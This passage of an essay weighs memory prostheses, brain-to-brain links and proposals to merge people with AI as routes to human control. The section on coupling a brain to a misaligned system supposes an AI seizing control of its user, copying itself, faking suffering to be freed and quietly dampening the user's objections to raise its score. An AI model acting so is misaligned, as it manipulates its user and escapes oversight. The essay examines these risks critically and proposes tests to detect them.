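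The model gives researchers a common vocabulary and shows why an audit of messages alone would miss part of how a group reached its decision. It does not predict how well a given group will perform. Cui and Yasseri built it from a narrative review of earlier work and did not test it in an experiment. Some of that work suggests that performance in human groups rises with the number of links between members up to a point and then falls. Cui and Yasseri also ask how to count AI members when several agents run on one language model. The override calculation suggests why the count matters. Five agents that share a model may miss the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people who reached their views separately.

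Louis Rosenberg, who founded the company Unanimous AI, has tried to improve how groups think together. In his early "swarm" system, people answer a question together by pulling a marker on a shared screen towards the option they prefer. Everyone sees the marker move and can adjust their pull, and software uses each person's behaviour to estimate how firmly they hold their view. A later version divides a large group into small ones that hold conversations at the same time, and AI agents carry points between them. Everyone can then take part in a discussion of manageable size while ideas still spread through the whole group.

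In a 2024 experiment, Rosenberg and colleagues gave groups of about 35 people questions from Raven's matrices, a standard test of reasoning with patterns. The groups got about 80 per cent right, compared with about 46 per cent for people who took the test alone. However, the company that makes the system produced the evidence, and part of the gain would come from pooling 35 people's answers in any way, since individual mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote. A fair test would compare the system with a vote by the same number of people, on questions whose answers the organisers don't already know. It would also need to vary what the AI agents pass on, because an agent that decides which arguments reach the other groups has some influence over the result, even if it never casts a vote, and participants couldn't easily notice what it left out.

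## Memory implants and linked brains, from 2011

People in Rosenberg's groups shared what they knew by talking, typing or pulling a marker across a screen. Some advocates of augmentation hope that groups will one day share memories more directly. "Shared memory" can mean a common external store (the only kind in everyday use), a device that supports one person's memory, or the transfer of memories from one brain to another.

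An external store is a collection of documents, messages and recordings that several people can consult without any connection to their brains. The water company might keep ten years of repair logs, and the engineer could ask an AI model when a certain valve last stuck. The model searches for passages close in meaning to her question and writes an answer from them. The store holds only what somebody recorded, but a colleague can check the answer against the log.

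A memory prosthesis is an implant that helps a person form or recall their own memories. Researchers have tested prototypes in small numbers of hospital patients, and the 2026 review *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes the field as "still largely exploratory". None of these trials transferred information from one patient to another.

Memory transfer would let a colleague remember the stuck valve without having been there or read the log. Nobody has done this with people. Experiments linking human brains have sent yes-or-no signals, and one experiment on rats came somewhat closer to transferring a memory.

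### Predicting what the hippocampus would have done

The hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain, is essential for forming new long-term memories of events. Signals within it pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1, and then towards the cortex. Theodore Berger and Dong Song at the University of Southern California, working with Robert Hampson and Sam Deadwyler at Wake Forest, set out to build a device that could carry these signals past damaged tissue.

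*Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains how the hippocampal device differs from other implants. A device for a paralysed person has a limb or a cursor at one end, and a hearing implant has sound. The hippocampal device has brain tissue at both ends, so it can convert one set of spikes into another even if nobody knows what either set means.

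The method has three steps:

1. Record spikes in CA3 and CA1 together while the subject performs a memory task.
2. Fit a model that predicts the CA1 spikes from the CA3 spikes.
3. In later trials, feed the model live CA3 activity and stimulate CA1 with the pattern it predicts.

The team used a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model, which takes spikes from many CA3 neurons and predicts the spikes of many CA1 neurons. In simplified form, the model estimates a voltage for each CA1 neuron:

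w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + n(t)

Here *u* is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, *a* is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, and *n* is random noise. The model predicts a spike whenever *w* reaches a threshold. The model is non-linear, so the effect of two input spikes close together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

The 2019 review *Memory Prosthesis* describes the early test in rats, which the team published in 2011. The rats had learned to press one lever, wait, and then choose the other. When the researchers chemically disrupted the connection between CA3 and CA1, the rats chose correctly less than half the time, no better than guessing. With the device running, they were right more than 90 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the device could make up for the disrupted connection. But the rats only had to remember which of two levers they had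 pressed, so the test provides little evidence about richer memories.

### Trials in patients

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the hippocampus of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. Eight such patients took part in the first human trial, which Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. Each patient saw a simple image, waited in front of a blank screen, and then picked the image out of four or five. The team built its model from the trials each patient got right and used the resulting patterns to stimulate the hippocampus in a later session.

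Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports a 37 per cent gain over baseline. In a second test, patients tried to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and the gain was 35 per cent. If these are relative gains, like those in the team's later papers, a patient who had recognised half the photographs would now recognise about two thirds.

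The gains were smaller when the team analysed 25 patients from the same pool. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) reported that patients with no history of head injury got 81 per cent of trials right with stimulation and 71 per cent without, a relative gain of about 15 per cent. They concluded that patients with earlier brain injuries benefited more, but the pooled gains in all three groups were between 14 and 16 per cent. They also left out pictures of buildings because one form of stimulation had consistently worsened memory for them, and this exclusion makes the result look better.

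The same study gives some reason to think that the pattern matters, not just the electricity. Among seven patients with serious head injuries, scores fell from 71 to 60 per cent when the team used random patterns or patterns for the wrong kind of picture. With so few patients, the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The MIMO model reproduces activity without identifying what the patient is remembering. A later method, the memory decoding model, is meant to identify the activity associated with particular content. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic … of stimulus features and categories*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested it on 14 patients. They recorded each patient's spikes during 150 trials with pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. A statistical classifier learned which spikes, at which moments, distinguished each category from the others. The team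 removed whatever the categories had in common and turned the rest into a fixed four-second pattern of pulses for each category. In the next session, a patient might receive her own "tool" pattern as a picture of a tool appeared.

The team tested 14 patients on five categories and got 67 results, because three of the 70 combinations had too few trials. Memory improved significantly in nine and worsened significantly in five. When the team deliberately used the wrong category's pattern, memory improved in seven and worsened in nine. The matching patterns did better, but the difference is small. Each patient had an average of only six or seven trials with the matching pattern in each category. Roeder and colleagues estimated the study's statistical power at about 10 per cent, which means it would miss most real effects of the size they had in mind. Testing 67 combinations would also produce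 about three significant results by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Researchers have tried to write specific content, but this experiment doesn't show that they can do it reliably.

Nearly all the gains came from six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. None of the four patients with intact memory who also received it on both sides improved in any category. Four patients are too few to settle whether the device could improve a healthy engineer's memory, but so far it has mostly helped people whose memory was already poor.

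Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that directly stimulating the hippocampus at high frequency often impairs memory when the stimulation isn't adjusted to what the brain is doing at the time. They note that the 2018 result has not yet been shown to apply generally. Their review excludes enhancement of healthy people because there is no ethical consensus on it.

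A different approach improves the timing of stimulation instead of supplying content. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, published in March 2026, describes a system that detects brain activity predicting that a person will forget the word she is studying, then stimulates the left lateral temporal cortex, an area at the side of the brain. This improved recall compared with lists learned without stimulation. Such a device might need much less information about an individual's memories, but for that reason it couldn't pass a memory to someone else.

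### Links between rats and between people

In February 2013, *A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information*, by Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues at Duke University, reported the first direct link between the brains of two rats. One rat pressed whichever of two levers had a light above it. Electrodes recorded its motor cortex, and a computer compared the number of spikes with an average from earlier trials. The bigger the difference, the more pulses the computer sent to the motor cortex of a second rat, which had no light to guide it. The second rat had already learned that a long train of pulses meant the right lever and a single pulse meant the left.

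The second rats chose correctly 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. In another task, the first rat used its whiskers to judge whether an opening was narrow or wide, and the second rats were right 62 per cent of the time. They did equally well when the first rat was in Brazil and the second in North Carolina. When the team unplugged the stimulation cable, their accuracy fell to chance, so the rats were not using some other cue.

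For a choice between two equally likely options, with errors equally common in both directions, the information per trial in bits is

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where *p* is the proportion correct. A rat that is always right receives one bit, and a rat that guesses receives none. At 64 per cent the lever task conveyed about 0.06 bits, and at 62 per cent the touch task conveyed about 0.04. Much of the loss was at the receiving end. When the researchers chose the pulses themselves during training, the rats were right about 79 per cent of the time, which is still only a quarter of a bit.

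In Scientific American's *We Can Now Send Thoughts Directly between Brains*, members of the team that first linked human brains called the experiments up to then simple proofs of concept, with one sender and one receiver. *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2018) extended the same combination of scalp recording and magnetic stimulation to groups of three. Two senders could see the whole screen of a Tetris-like game, while a receiver in another room could see only the falling block and had to decide whether to rotate it to fill a gap at the bottom.

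Each sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second for "rotate" or one flashing 15 times a second for "do not rotate". The flashing produces a rhythm of the same frequency in the visual cortex, which an electrode at the back of the head can pick up. A computer then sent the receiver one magnetic pulse for each sender. A strong pulse made the receiver see a flash of light, meaning "rotate", and a weak one did not. The receiver answered the same way, by looking at one of two flashing lights. The senders saw the result and could send a correction before the block landed.

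Five groups each played 16 rounds of the game and got 81 per cent right on average, or 13 out of 16. The software made one sender unreliable by reversing that person's message in ten of the rounds. Receivers could learn which sender to trust because they saw the outcome of every round, and they came to rely more on the other sender as the session went on.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much the receivers' decisions depended on each sender's decisions. They found 0.336 bits per exchange for the reliable sender and 0.051 for the unreliable one, or roughly 0.39 together. An exchange took at least 18 seconds, because decoding a sender's choice took 10 seconds and safety rules required 8 seconds between the magnetic pulses. The comparison below uses these figures and, for the rats, the sum of the two animals' average response times.

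| Link | Information per exchange | Time per exchange | Average time to pass one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, lever task | 0.06 bits | 34 seconds | About 9 minutes |
| Rats, touch task | 0.04 bits | 5 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| BrainNet, both senders | 0.39 bits | At least 18 seconds | At least 47 seconds |
| A spoken "yes" or "no" | 1 bit | About 1 second | About 1 second |

Ordinary speech conveys information much faster than a string of yeses and noes. If someone speaks two words a second and each word carries five bits, as if the listener had to pick it from 32 equally likely words, the rate is ten bits per second, several hundred times that of BrainNet. The engineer could say "The north valve sticks when it is cold, so turn it back before you force it" in eight seconds, while BrainNet would take about an hour to send the same sentence, even with perfect error correction.

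Better equipment would raise these rates. Pais-Vieira and colleagues expected gains from recording more neurons and stimulating through more electrodes, but did not claim to know the limit. Jiang and colleagues suggested recording with brain scanners, which give finer spatial detail, and stimulating areas that handle meaning. The rates therefore don't show that linked brains will always be slower than speech. But the experiments also depended on a code agreed in advance, since participants had to understand the rules of the game already to know that a flash of light meant "rotate".

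Other experiments pooled the activity of several brains. Jiang and colleagues describe one in which three monkeys jointly controlled a virtual arm, with no signals sent back into their brains. In a 2015 study by Pais-Vieira's group, several rats with linked brains solved simple computing problems, including forecasting the weather from local airport data. The rats did not know they were forecasting or working together. The researchers had decided how to represent the weather as stimulation and how to read the forecast from the rats' activity. The rats solved problems as a group only in a limited sense, and the experiment is a poor model for people who want to reason together and understand the answer.

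### Why copying a memory is a different problem

Patients in the memory trials received patterns from their own brains while they were looking at the picture, so the stimulation supported a memory that was already forming. To give the engineer's memory of the valve to a colleague who had never seen it, a device would have to supply the content itself, in a form his brain could use.

No neuron in his brain is known to correspond to a given neuron in hers. Even if both had electrodes in CA1, the tips would be beside different cells, with different connections and histories. This is why the memory decoding model produced a separate "tool" pattern for every patient, and why Mo and colleagues say a MIMO prosthesis requires an individual model. People may also store different things about the same scene. In an example from Roeder and colleagues, two people see a penguin on an iceberg, and one is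 mainly interested in the penguin and the other in the ice.

A device would therefore have to translate the engineer's brain activity into her colleague's. Researchers could build such a translator by showing both people the same pictures and recording from both. If **a** is the engineer's activity for a picture and **b** is her colleague's, the researchers could look for the matrix W that makes W**a** as close as possible to **b** across all the pictures. They could then record her activity during a new event and use W to estimate what his would have been.

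With 16 electrodes in each person, W contains 256 numbers, and a few hundred pictures might be enough to estimate them. But 16 electrodes capture very little of a memory. With 1,000 neurons in each person, W contains a million numbers, and a few hundred pictures would leave most of them undetermined unless the researchers could assume that W had a simpler structure. The translator would also learn only from experiences that both people had shared, but a memory worth copying is one that the colleague lacks. The translator might work for a new arrangement of familiar things, such as a known valve in a known room, but it would be much less dependable for something unlike anything in his experience.

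Translating through labels is easier. A decoder could identify "tool" in one patient's activity, and a stimulator could then give a second patient their own "tool" pattern. But a choice among five categories carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, and the first patient could convey the same thing by saying "tool".

The best evidence for anything closer to transfer comes from rats. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler and colleagues (2013) took CA1 patterns from donor rats and used them to stimulate recipient rats that were unfamiliar with the delays in a memory task. The recipients did better with the patterns than without them, so a pattern from one brain can sometimes be useful in another. However, the patterns seem to have helped the recipients encode information that the task itself provided, which falls short of giving a rat the memory of an event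 it never experienced. Roeder and colleagues (2022) put "transferred" in quotation marks when they mentioned earlier work of this kind, and said it had worked only in a limited manner.

Researchers later tried to link corresponding brain areas. *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface* (2021) notes that earlier links involving humans had joined areas that do not correspond, and describes a link between the hearing systems of a guinea pig and a person. Matching the areas may make sensations easier to translate, because early sensory areas have a fairly regular layout. It is less clear how to do this for a memory, which draws on many areas and on whatever else the person knows.

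Even if the translation were perfect, the memory might not last. The colleague's brain would have to store the new activity and connect it to what he already knew. Otherwise, he might have only a brief impression of a valve. Mo and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers created false memories in rodents by using light to control selected neurons. These experiments show that artificial activity can leave a lasting trace. But the method is unsuitable for long-term use in people, and the researchers reactivated cells in an animal's own brain rather than translating activity from another's.

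### What linked minds could add to language

Interest in linking brains comes partly from the difficulty of putting some knowledge into words. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* gives the example of a surgeon or violinist who cannot tell a novice exactly how to move the fingers, because people have no conscious access to their own fine motor control. Even brilliant teachers can struggle to explain an abstract idea. If a link between brains could convey such knowledge, a group could use what its members now have to learn separately over years.

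niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* collected arguments about whether BCIs could help make AI safe, and a reader replied that people could become superintelligent together by linking their brains. The reader thought this would be safer than building a general AI, because humans already share human values on average. Under this proposal, narrow AI systems would only have to learn to translate between brains. Pais-Vieira and colleagues imagined a grid of connected brains as an "organic computer" that might solve problems no ordinary computer could, though their experiment didn't test this. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still discusses an "Internet of Brains" as a route to collective intelligence and gives BrainNet as a working example.

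One objection to linking brains is that people already have a very good way to exchange the contents of their minds. niplav objects that merging with AI is mostly faster interaction, and that a person at a keyboard can probably perform the same operations more slowly. The argument also applies to links between people. If two engineers disagree about a repair, a faster connection may shorten the discussion, but they still have to work out who is right.

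Documents also have advantages that a transferred memory might lack. A thousand people can read a repair log, even ten years after it was written, and it can carry a date and a signature. If the engineer finds a mistake in it, she can correct it for everyone. If a false memory were copied into several colleagues, each might feel they had seen the event themselves. Their agreement would then be weak evidence, as is agreement among several agents running on one model.

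The example of the surgeon's fingers is harder to dismiss, because no document fully replaces practice. But a novice can already learn from demonstrations, video and a teacher who moves her hands into position, and a direct link would have to fit one person's skill to another person's hands and brain. Such a link seems more likely to shorten this training than to replace it.

A useful experiment would have the same people work on the same problem for the same amount of time, once through a brain link and once by talking. BrainNet didn't make this comparison. Its participants sat in separate rooms and could communicate only through the interface, although the senders could have told the receiver by phone which way to turn the block.

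## Proposals to merge with AI, from 2014

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, considered how something far more intelligent than people might arise. He thought brain-computer interfaces were an unlikely route, and doubted that connecting a brain to a computer would achieve much that a screen and keyboard could not.

One of his reasons was that surgery can cause infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and a decline in mental abilities. A paralysed person may accept these risks because she has much to gain. For a healthy person to accept them, an implant would have to offer much more than a device outside her body.

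He also pointed out that people already have a fast interface in the retina. It sends nearly ten million bits per second to the brain, about ten times Vinge's estimate for a link through the optic nerve, and a large area of cortex specialises in interpreting them. Finally, sending more data to the brain wouldn't make a person think faster unless the parts that interpret data improved as well.

niplav notes that Bostrom was asking whether BCIs could produce superintelligence, and that his chapter does not deal with whether the result would be aligned. His objections therefore leave a gap on both sides. A modest implant might help people stay in control without making anyone superintelligent, and an implant that overcame all three objections might still be dangerous.

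### Musk, Altman and Buterin

In talks in 2016 and 2017, Elon Musk argued that a faster connection to computers would let people form a closer unit with AI and make them less likely to be left behind. He said that input is fast, because people can see, but that output is very slow, especially for someone tapping on a phone with two thumbs. He regarded people with phones as cyborgs already, held back by this poor connection. Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, according to *The Merge*, Vance's magazine story about the company and its first patient, Noland Arbaugh. Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor with his mind.

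Bostrom's point about the eye doesn't apply to output, because the eye sends nothing outwards. But his point about interpretation has a counterpart here, since a faster output channel helps only if people form intentions faster than their hands can express them. The water-company engineer may spend most of her time working out what to tell her agents rather than typing it. Researchers have tried to measure whether people do form intentions faster than they can express them.

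Musk also had a view of what a merge would feel like, which the writer Tim Urban explained in a 2017 essay that niplav quotes. The AI would be a third layer of the mind, added to the cortex and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and drives. If the AI solved a problem, the person would feel that she had solved it. If the AI disagreed with her, the conflict would feel like wanting to work and also wanting to put it off. niplav finds the comparison misleading, because the limbic system is not a more intelligent planner with different goals. People therefore can't learn much about living with an AI from their experience of living with their own drives.

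Musk still gives the same purpose for Neuralink. In *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, Olson (2026) reports that Musk planned to increase production that year to help humans keep pace with superintelligent AI. She adds that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build such AI, wants to delay having children until implants can augment the children's intelligence.

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He wanted a single team whose members all cared about one another's well-being, and called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, people would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. He was open to different methods of merging, which might involve electrodes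 or only a very close friendship with a chatbot.

Altman believed the merge had already begun. His evidence was that phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and he had become addicted to the internet. These are odd examples for someone who recommends merging, because in each of them people lose some control to software that serves its makers' goals. In *We're not in The Merge*, Hudson (2017) objected that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them.

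His later statements are milder. In "The Gentle Singularity", an essay that Fortune (2026) dates to June 2025, he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that augment people, not entities that replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his 2017 post and took it as an attempt to calm fears about layoffs.

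In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin begins his case for brain implants by arguing that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government is powerful enough to catch every small group with a few suitable chips. Such an AI might think a thousand times faster than people, and people using tools with their hands could not compete with it. An implant would shorten the loop between person and machine and reduce the mental effort of getting a computer to find facts or carry out a plan. According to ForkLog, he concludes that controlled interaction between people and machines is the most natural way to reach a superintelligent future in which people keep real influence.

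Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 per cent. He also took seriously the fear that an organisation strong enough to prevent this would become a totalitarian world government. Merging with AI appeals to him because it might avoid both outcomes. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave similar odds of disaster but suspected that merging was a vain hope. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* raises a similar concern about enforcement and predicts that people will need a faster "fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world.

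A faster loop does not necessarily give a person more control over what happens. People take about a fifth of a second to react even to a flash of light, so a five-millisecond loop would run about 40 times before a person could object to anything. The person would have to set limits in advance, as they would with an AI outside their head.

### Merge Labs and the proposals of 2026

Merge Labs launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI, Bain Capital, the video-game developer Gabe Newell and others. It is reportedly a spin-off of Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that worked on brain-computer interfaces (Observer, *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink*, 2026). Sam Altman is a co-founder and sits on the board. OpenAI says he is taking part in a personal capacity.

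Another co-founder, Alex Blania, explained his reasons in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. He had been thinking about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. He came to believe that a device that made people more creative and helped them understand more was as important as AGI, because it would make the technology meaningful to them. After talking to many scientists, he and his colleagues decided that no existing approach would produce such a device.

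The company wants to read from and write to much more of the brain without putting electrodes into it, using ultrasound and molecules that interact with neurons. It plans to start with medical trials and eventually offer the technology to as many people as possible. Co-founder Sumner Norman thinks restoring lost abilities and adding new ones lie on a continuum. But most of the technology does not yet exist in a usable form. According to Core Memory, no current gene therapy could spread widely enough across the brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Blania acknowledges "a lot of scientific risk", and the company is thinking in "decades rather than years".

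Merge Labs describes its mission as connecting biological and artificial intelligence "to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The word "agency" suggests some concern with control, but in its statement about the investment, OpenAI presents the implant mainly as a better way to use AI and does not explain how it would keep people in charge of more capable AI. OpenAI also expects AI software to work out what users intend from limited and noisy signals, so the software would have some influence over what counts as the user's intention.

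D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who spent years building AI, made a more dramatic case in *Why humans should merge with AI*, a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026. He told his audience to "eat the AI". A machine-made summary, Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), gives the biological comparison behind the slogan. About two billion years ago, bacteria began to produce oxygen, which caused a mass extinction. One cell then combined with another, which became the mitochondrion, the part of a complex cell that supplies its energy. Phoenix thinks people face a similar choice, because AI that remains separate will replace them.

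The comparison leaves out an important reason why that merger lasted. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes and cannot live on their own, so anything that kills the cell kills them too. But a company can copy an AI model, run it elsewhere and keep using it after a user dies. Unless something ties the model's future to the user's, evolution gives little reason to expect the two to have common interests.

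Phoenix also predicted that people would resist implants at first and then accept them, as they did with smartphones. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), which reposted the opening of a sceptical news report. He may be right about adoption, but if competition drives people to accept an implant, it will also give them a reason to let the AI make more of the decisions.

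Other companies have adopted the same goal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, and in September 2026 he joined the start-up Subsense. Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that Subsense is developing an interface made of nanoparticles that users would snort.

In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto published on 2 October, Saturnin Pugnet (2026) explicitly presents merging with AI as a way to align it. He starts from what he calls the bandwidth problem, which is that AI is becoming more capable while people's ability to direct and understand it is not keeping up. He distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which constrains the machine from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which connects human values and intentions to the machine directly. He expects control to work for a few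 more years and thinks only integration can last. He argues that people must settle the terms while they still can, in a period he calls the Phase Lock Window.

Pugnet wants brain-computer interfaces to reveal how the brain works, as a model for designing AI, to supply brain signals for training AI in what people want, and to carry more information between mind and machine. Only the last of these requires a lasting connection, since developers could do the first two by recording volunteers and then building a separate AI. Integration would still require control, because somebody has to check that the connection conveys a person's values correctly and be able to shut it off if it doesn't. Integration could also come too late if Pugnet is right that control will hold for only a few years and Merge Labs is right to think in decades.

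### Empowering people without a merge

In 2024 Buterin asked whether AI was humanity's next big tool or an alternative to humanity. The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks people can still choose. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining three properties in one system: autonomy (acting independently), generality (a wide range of abilities) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He would prohibit systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and would build "Tool AI" that does not. For example, the water company could use a program that predicts pump failures better than any engineer but cannot order parts or do anything else.

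"Engineering the future", the chapter on tools in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, sets two conditions for meaningful human control. People must make the important decisions themselves, and when a system acts alone, its designers must state how likely it is to exceed its limits and give good reason to believe the figure. Ideally they would prove mathematically that, for example, the off switch always works, but such proofs are currently possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties. Aguirre admits that powerful tools would still bring misuse, manipulation and job losses, and says only that people may be able to manage them.

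He argues that it is worth waiting to build AGI, even if it would bring benefits that tools cannot. People could still build it later, once they knew how to do so safely, whereas a disaster might be permanent. He wants to give people with powerful AI tools a chance to solve the problems first.

A merge might recreate the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre wants to avoid, with the person supplying the autonomy and the AI supplying the rest. The AI might still count as a tool if the person really made the important decisions, but if they mostly went along with its suggestions, the pair would behave much like the systems Aguirre would prohibit.

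In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They favour augmenting human intelligence during the halt, in the hope that smarter people could work out how to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had earlier told a TED audience that he knew of nothing resembling a real engineering plan for surviving superintelligence (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

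They agree with advocates of a merge that people as they are now cannot cope with superintelligent AI. But in their plan, augmented people would remain separate from AI and study how to make it safe. The halt also weakens one of niplav's objections to augmentation, that brain-computer interfaces would help researchers make AI more powerful as much as they would help others make it safe. If governments had stopped research on making AI more powerful, more of the benefit would go to safety research.

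Both alternatives depend on enforcement. Buterin thinks enforcement would require a world government, while Aguirre thinks governments could enforce limits through the handful of companies that make specialised AI chips. Which view is right depends largely on how much hardware a dangerous AI needs. If it needs a large data centre, inspectors could find it, but Buterin's worry becomes much more serious if better software eventually lets a small group build one on a few ordinary machines.

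### The argument for a merge

Advocates put the case in different ways, but its main steps are roughly these:

1. Somebody will build AI far more capable than unaided people, and nobody can prevent this at an acceptable cost.
2. People cannot control such AI for long from the outside.
3. A person closely coupled to AI would be capable enough to hold her own against AI that is not coupled to anyone.
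4. Her goals would direct the coupled system.
5. Enough people could merge before separate AI became too powerful to resist.

Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares all reject the first step. The fifth step depends on how quickly the two technologies develop, and Merge Labs' own timescale is not encouraging.

niplav's doubts about the third step come from a simple calculation. Suppose an implant makes people twice as good at supervising AI. The next time AI doubles in capability, the advantage disappears. More generally, an implant that multiplies a person's ability by *k* makes up for log₂ *k* doublings, so even a tenfold improvement is worth only about 3.3.

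In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Trent McConaghy suggests a way round this. His slides describe a person with a silicon "co-brain" that has at least 100 times the storage and computing power of the biological one. Each generation of devices improves it, so the person's abilities grow along with AI instead of receiving a single boost. That would answer the calculation, but if the person is to work 100 times as fast as before, her biological brain can do at most 1 per cent of the work at its old speed. A rival could drop the biological part and be faster still. niplav also raises the possibility that AI without a human part could outcompete merged systems.

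The biggest difficulty is that the second and fourth steps conflict. If developers cannot get a separate AI to pursue what people want, it is unclear why they could do so with an AI connected to someone's brain. If they can, the separate AI is already aligned, and people don't need to merge with it to be safe. They might still want to merge for other reasons, such as to avoid being left as well-kept pets.

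### Coupling a brain to a misaligned system

A merge with a misaligned AI could be worse than no merge. An AI confined to a computer has to influence people through words and pictures. If it could also stimulate the brain, niplav argues, it might take control of a person and use her to act in the world, for example to start more copies of itself on other machines. Limiting the connection to a few brain regions might not be enough, because brain regions are not neatly separated. Humans have had a lot of practice at resisting manipulation by speech, but they had no need to evolve defenses against hostile signals sent straight to their neurons.

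A device that could only read brain activity would rule out this kind of attack, but the AI could still learn about human psychology from the recordings and manipulate its user through whatever she looked at. niplav imagines someone inspecting a neural network with tools that display its inner workings. If the AI understood both the tools and the person, it might alter itself so that the display suggested it was suffering and should be set free.

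Any AI with goals different from its partner's would also have a reason to get rid of her influence. Suppose the engineer's co-processor is scored on the number of repairs completed each week. She keeps cancelling cheap repairs that won't last, and each cancellation lowers the score. The AI would do better if it made her cancel less often, whether or not it disliked her. Slightly reducing the unease she feels when she reads a bad plan might be enough.

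niplav does describe forms of merging that might help even with an AI that is not fully aligned. An AI could show a person possible outcomes, read from her brain how much she wanted each one, and then look for ways to bring about her favourites. But niplav doubts that the brain contains a clear list of ultimate goals for the AI to read. A fast connection might also let a person follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and stop it when it began to conceal something.

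The most promising of these ideas is to replace the dangerous parts of the AI with a person. If long-term planning is where an AI is most likely to go wrong, a person with an implant could make the long-term plans while the AI handled only the next few steps. The AI would have no long-term goals, so developers wouldn't need to make sure those goals were good. However, this would slow the system down, and developers would have to be sure that the AI had not started planning further ahead.

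After weighing these arguments in 2021, niplav valued research on brain-computer interfaces for alignment perhaps 1.5 times as much as before, but still preferred other approaches. niplav also complained that nobody had published a clear account of how merging was supposed to make AI safe. Pugnet tries to provide one in a manifesto that proposes connecting human values to the machine, but assumes that engineers can find those values in the brain and that the machine will follow them.

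### Could an AI grow up as part of a person?

Some advocates see a merge as the extension of one person's mind, not the joining of two parties with separate goals. In his slides, McConaghy asks whether people can align something a thousand times smarter than they are, and answers "Start with 1x." On this view, the AI begins as a small addition to someone's mind, no more capable than she is. She uses and corrects it every day, and it grows only as an extension of her thinking. He compares it to a bicycle or a keyboard, which becomes part of its user during use. He tells his audience that "it's all still you!" even when the silicon part has become far more powerful than the biological part.

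The reply has some merit, because an AI that developed from scratch alongside one person would have no earlier goals to hide, and she could correct its mistakes while they were still small enough for her to recognise. But nobody plans to build an AI that way. OpenAI intends to work with Merge Labs on scientific foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular uses. Such a model may already have acquired unwanted tendencies before its user first interacts with it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test, which suggests that developers cannot yet rule out such tendencies.

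An AI also doesn't come to share someone's goals just by adapting to her. The feeds on Altman's phone, which he found so hard to resist, had learned a lot about him, and he had come to rely on them, but they still served the companies that ran them. Whether an AI shares its user's goals depends on what its training rewards. A co-processor rewarded when its user approves could learn either to give her what she wants or to influence her so that she approves.

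The feeling that the AI is part of oneself is also weak evidence. Urban wrote that he first imagined Musk's third layer as a voice in his head, then one night understood that the AI would be him. He had never used such a device, so only the way he imagined it had changed. A smoker's craving also feels like her own, but she may still wish she didn't have it.

Experiments could give better evidence. Researchers could train a co-processor with one person for several months and then set tasks in which the device would score well by doing something she had said she did not want. If it did that thing anyway, it would have a goal that was not hers. They could also have her make some decisions with the stimulation on and others with it off, then review them all a week later with it off, without telling her which were which. If she rejected many more of the assisted decisions, that would suggest the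 device had been steering her.

Another test would be to disconnect the AI from the engineer and let it run on its own. A true extension of her should have nothing to pursue without her. If the AI kept ordering parts and rearranging repairs towards some end of its own, the claim that it had no separate goals would be false.

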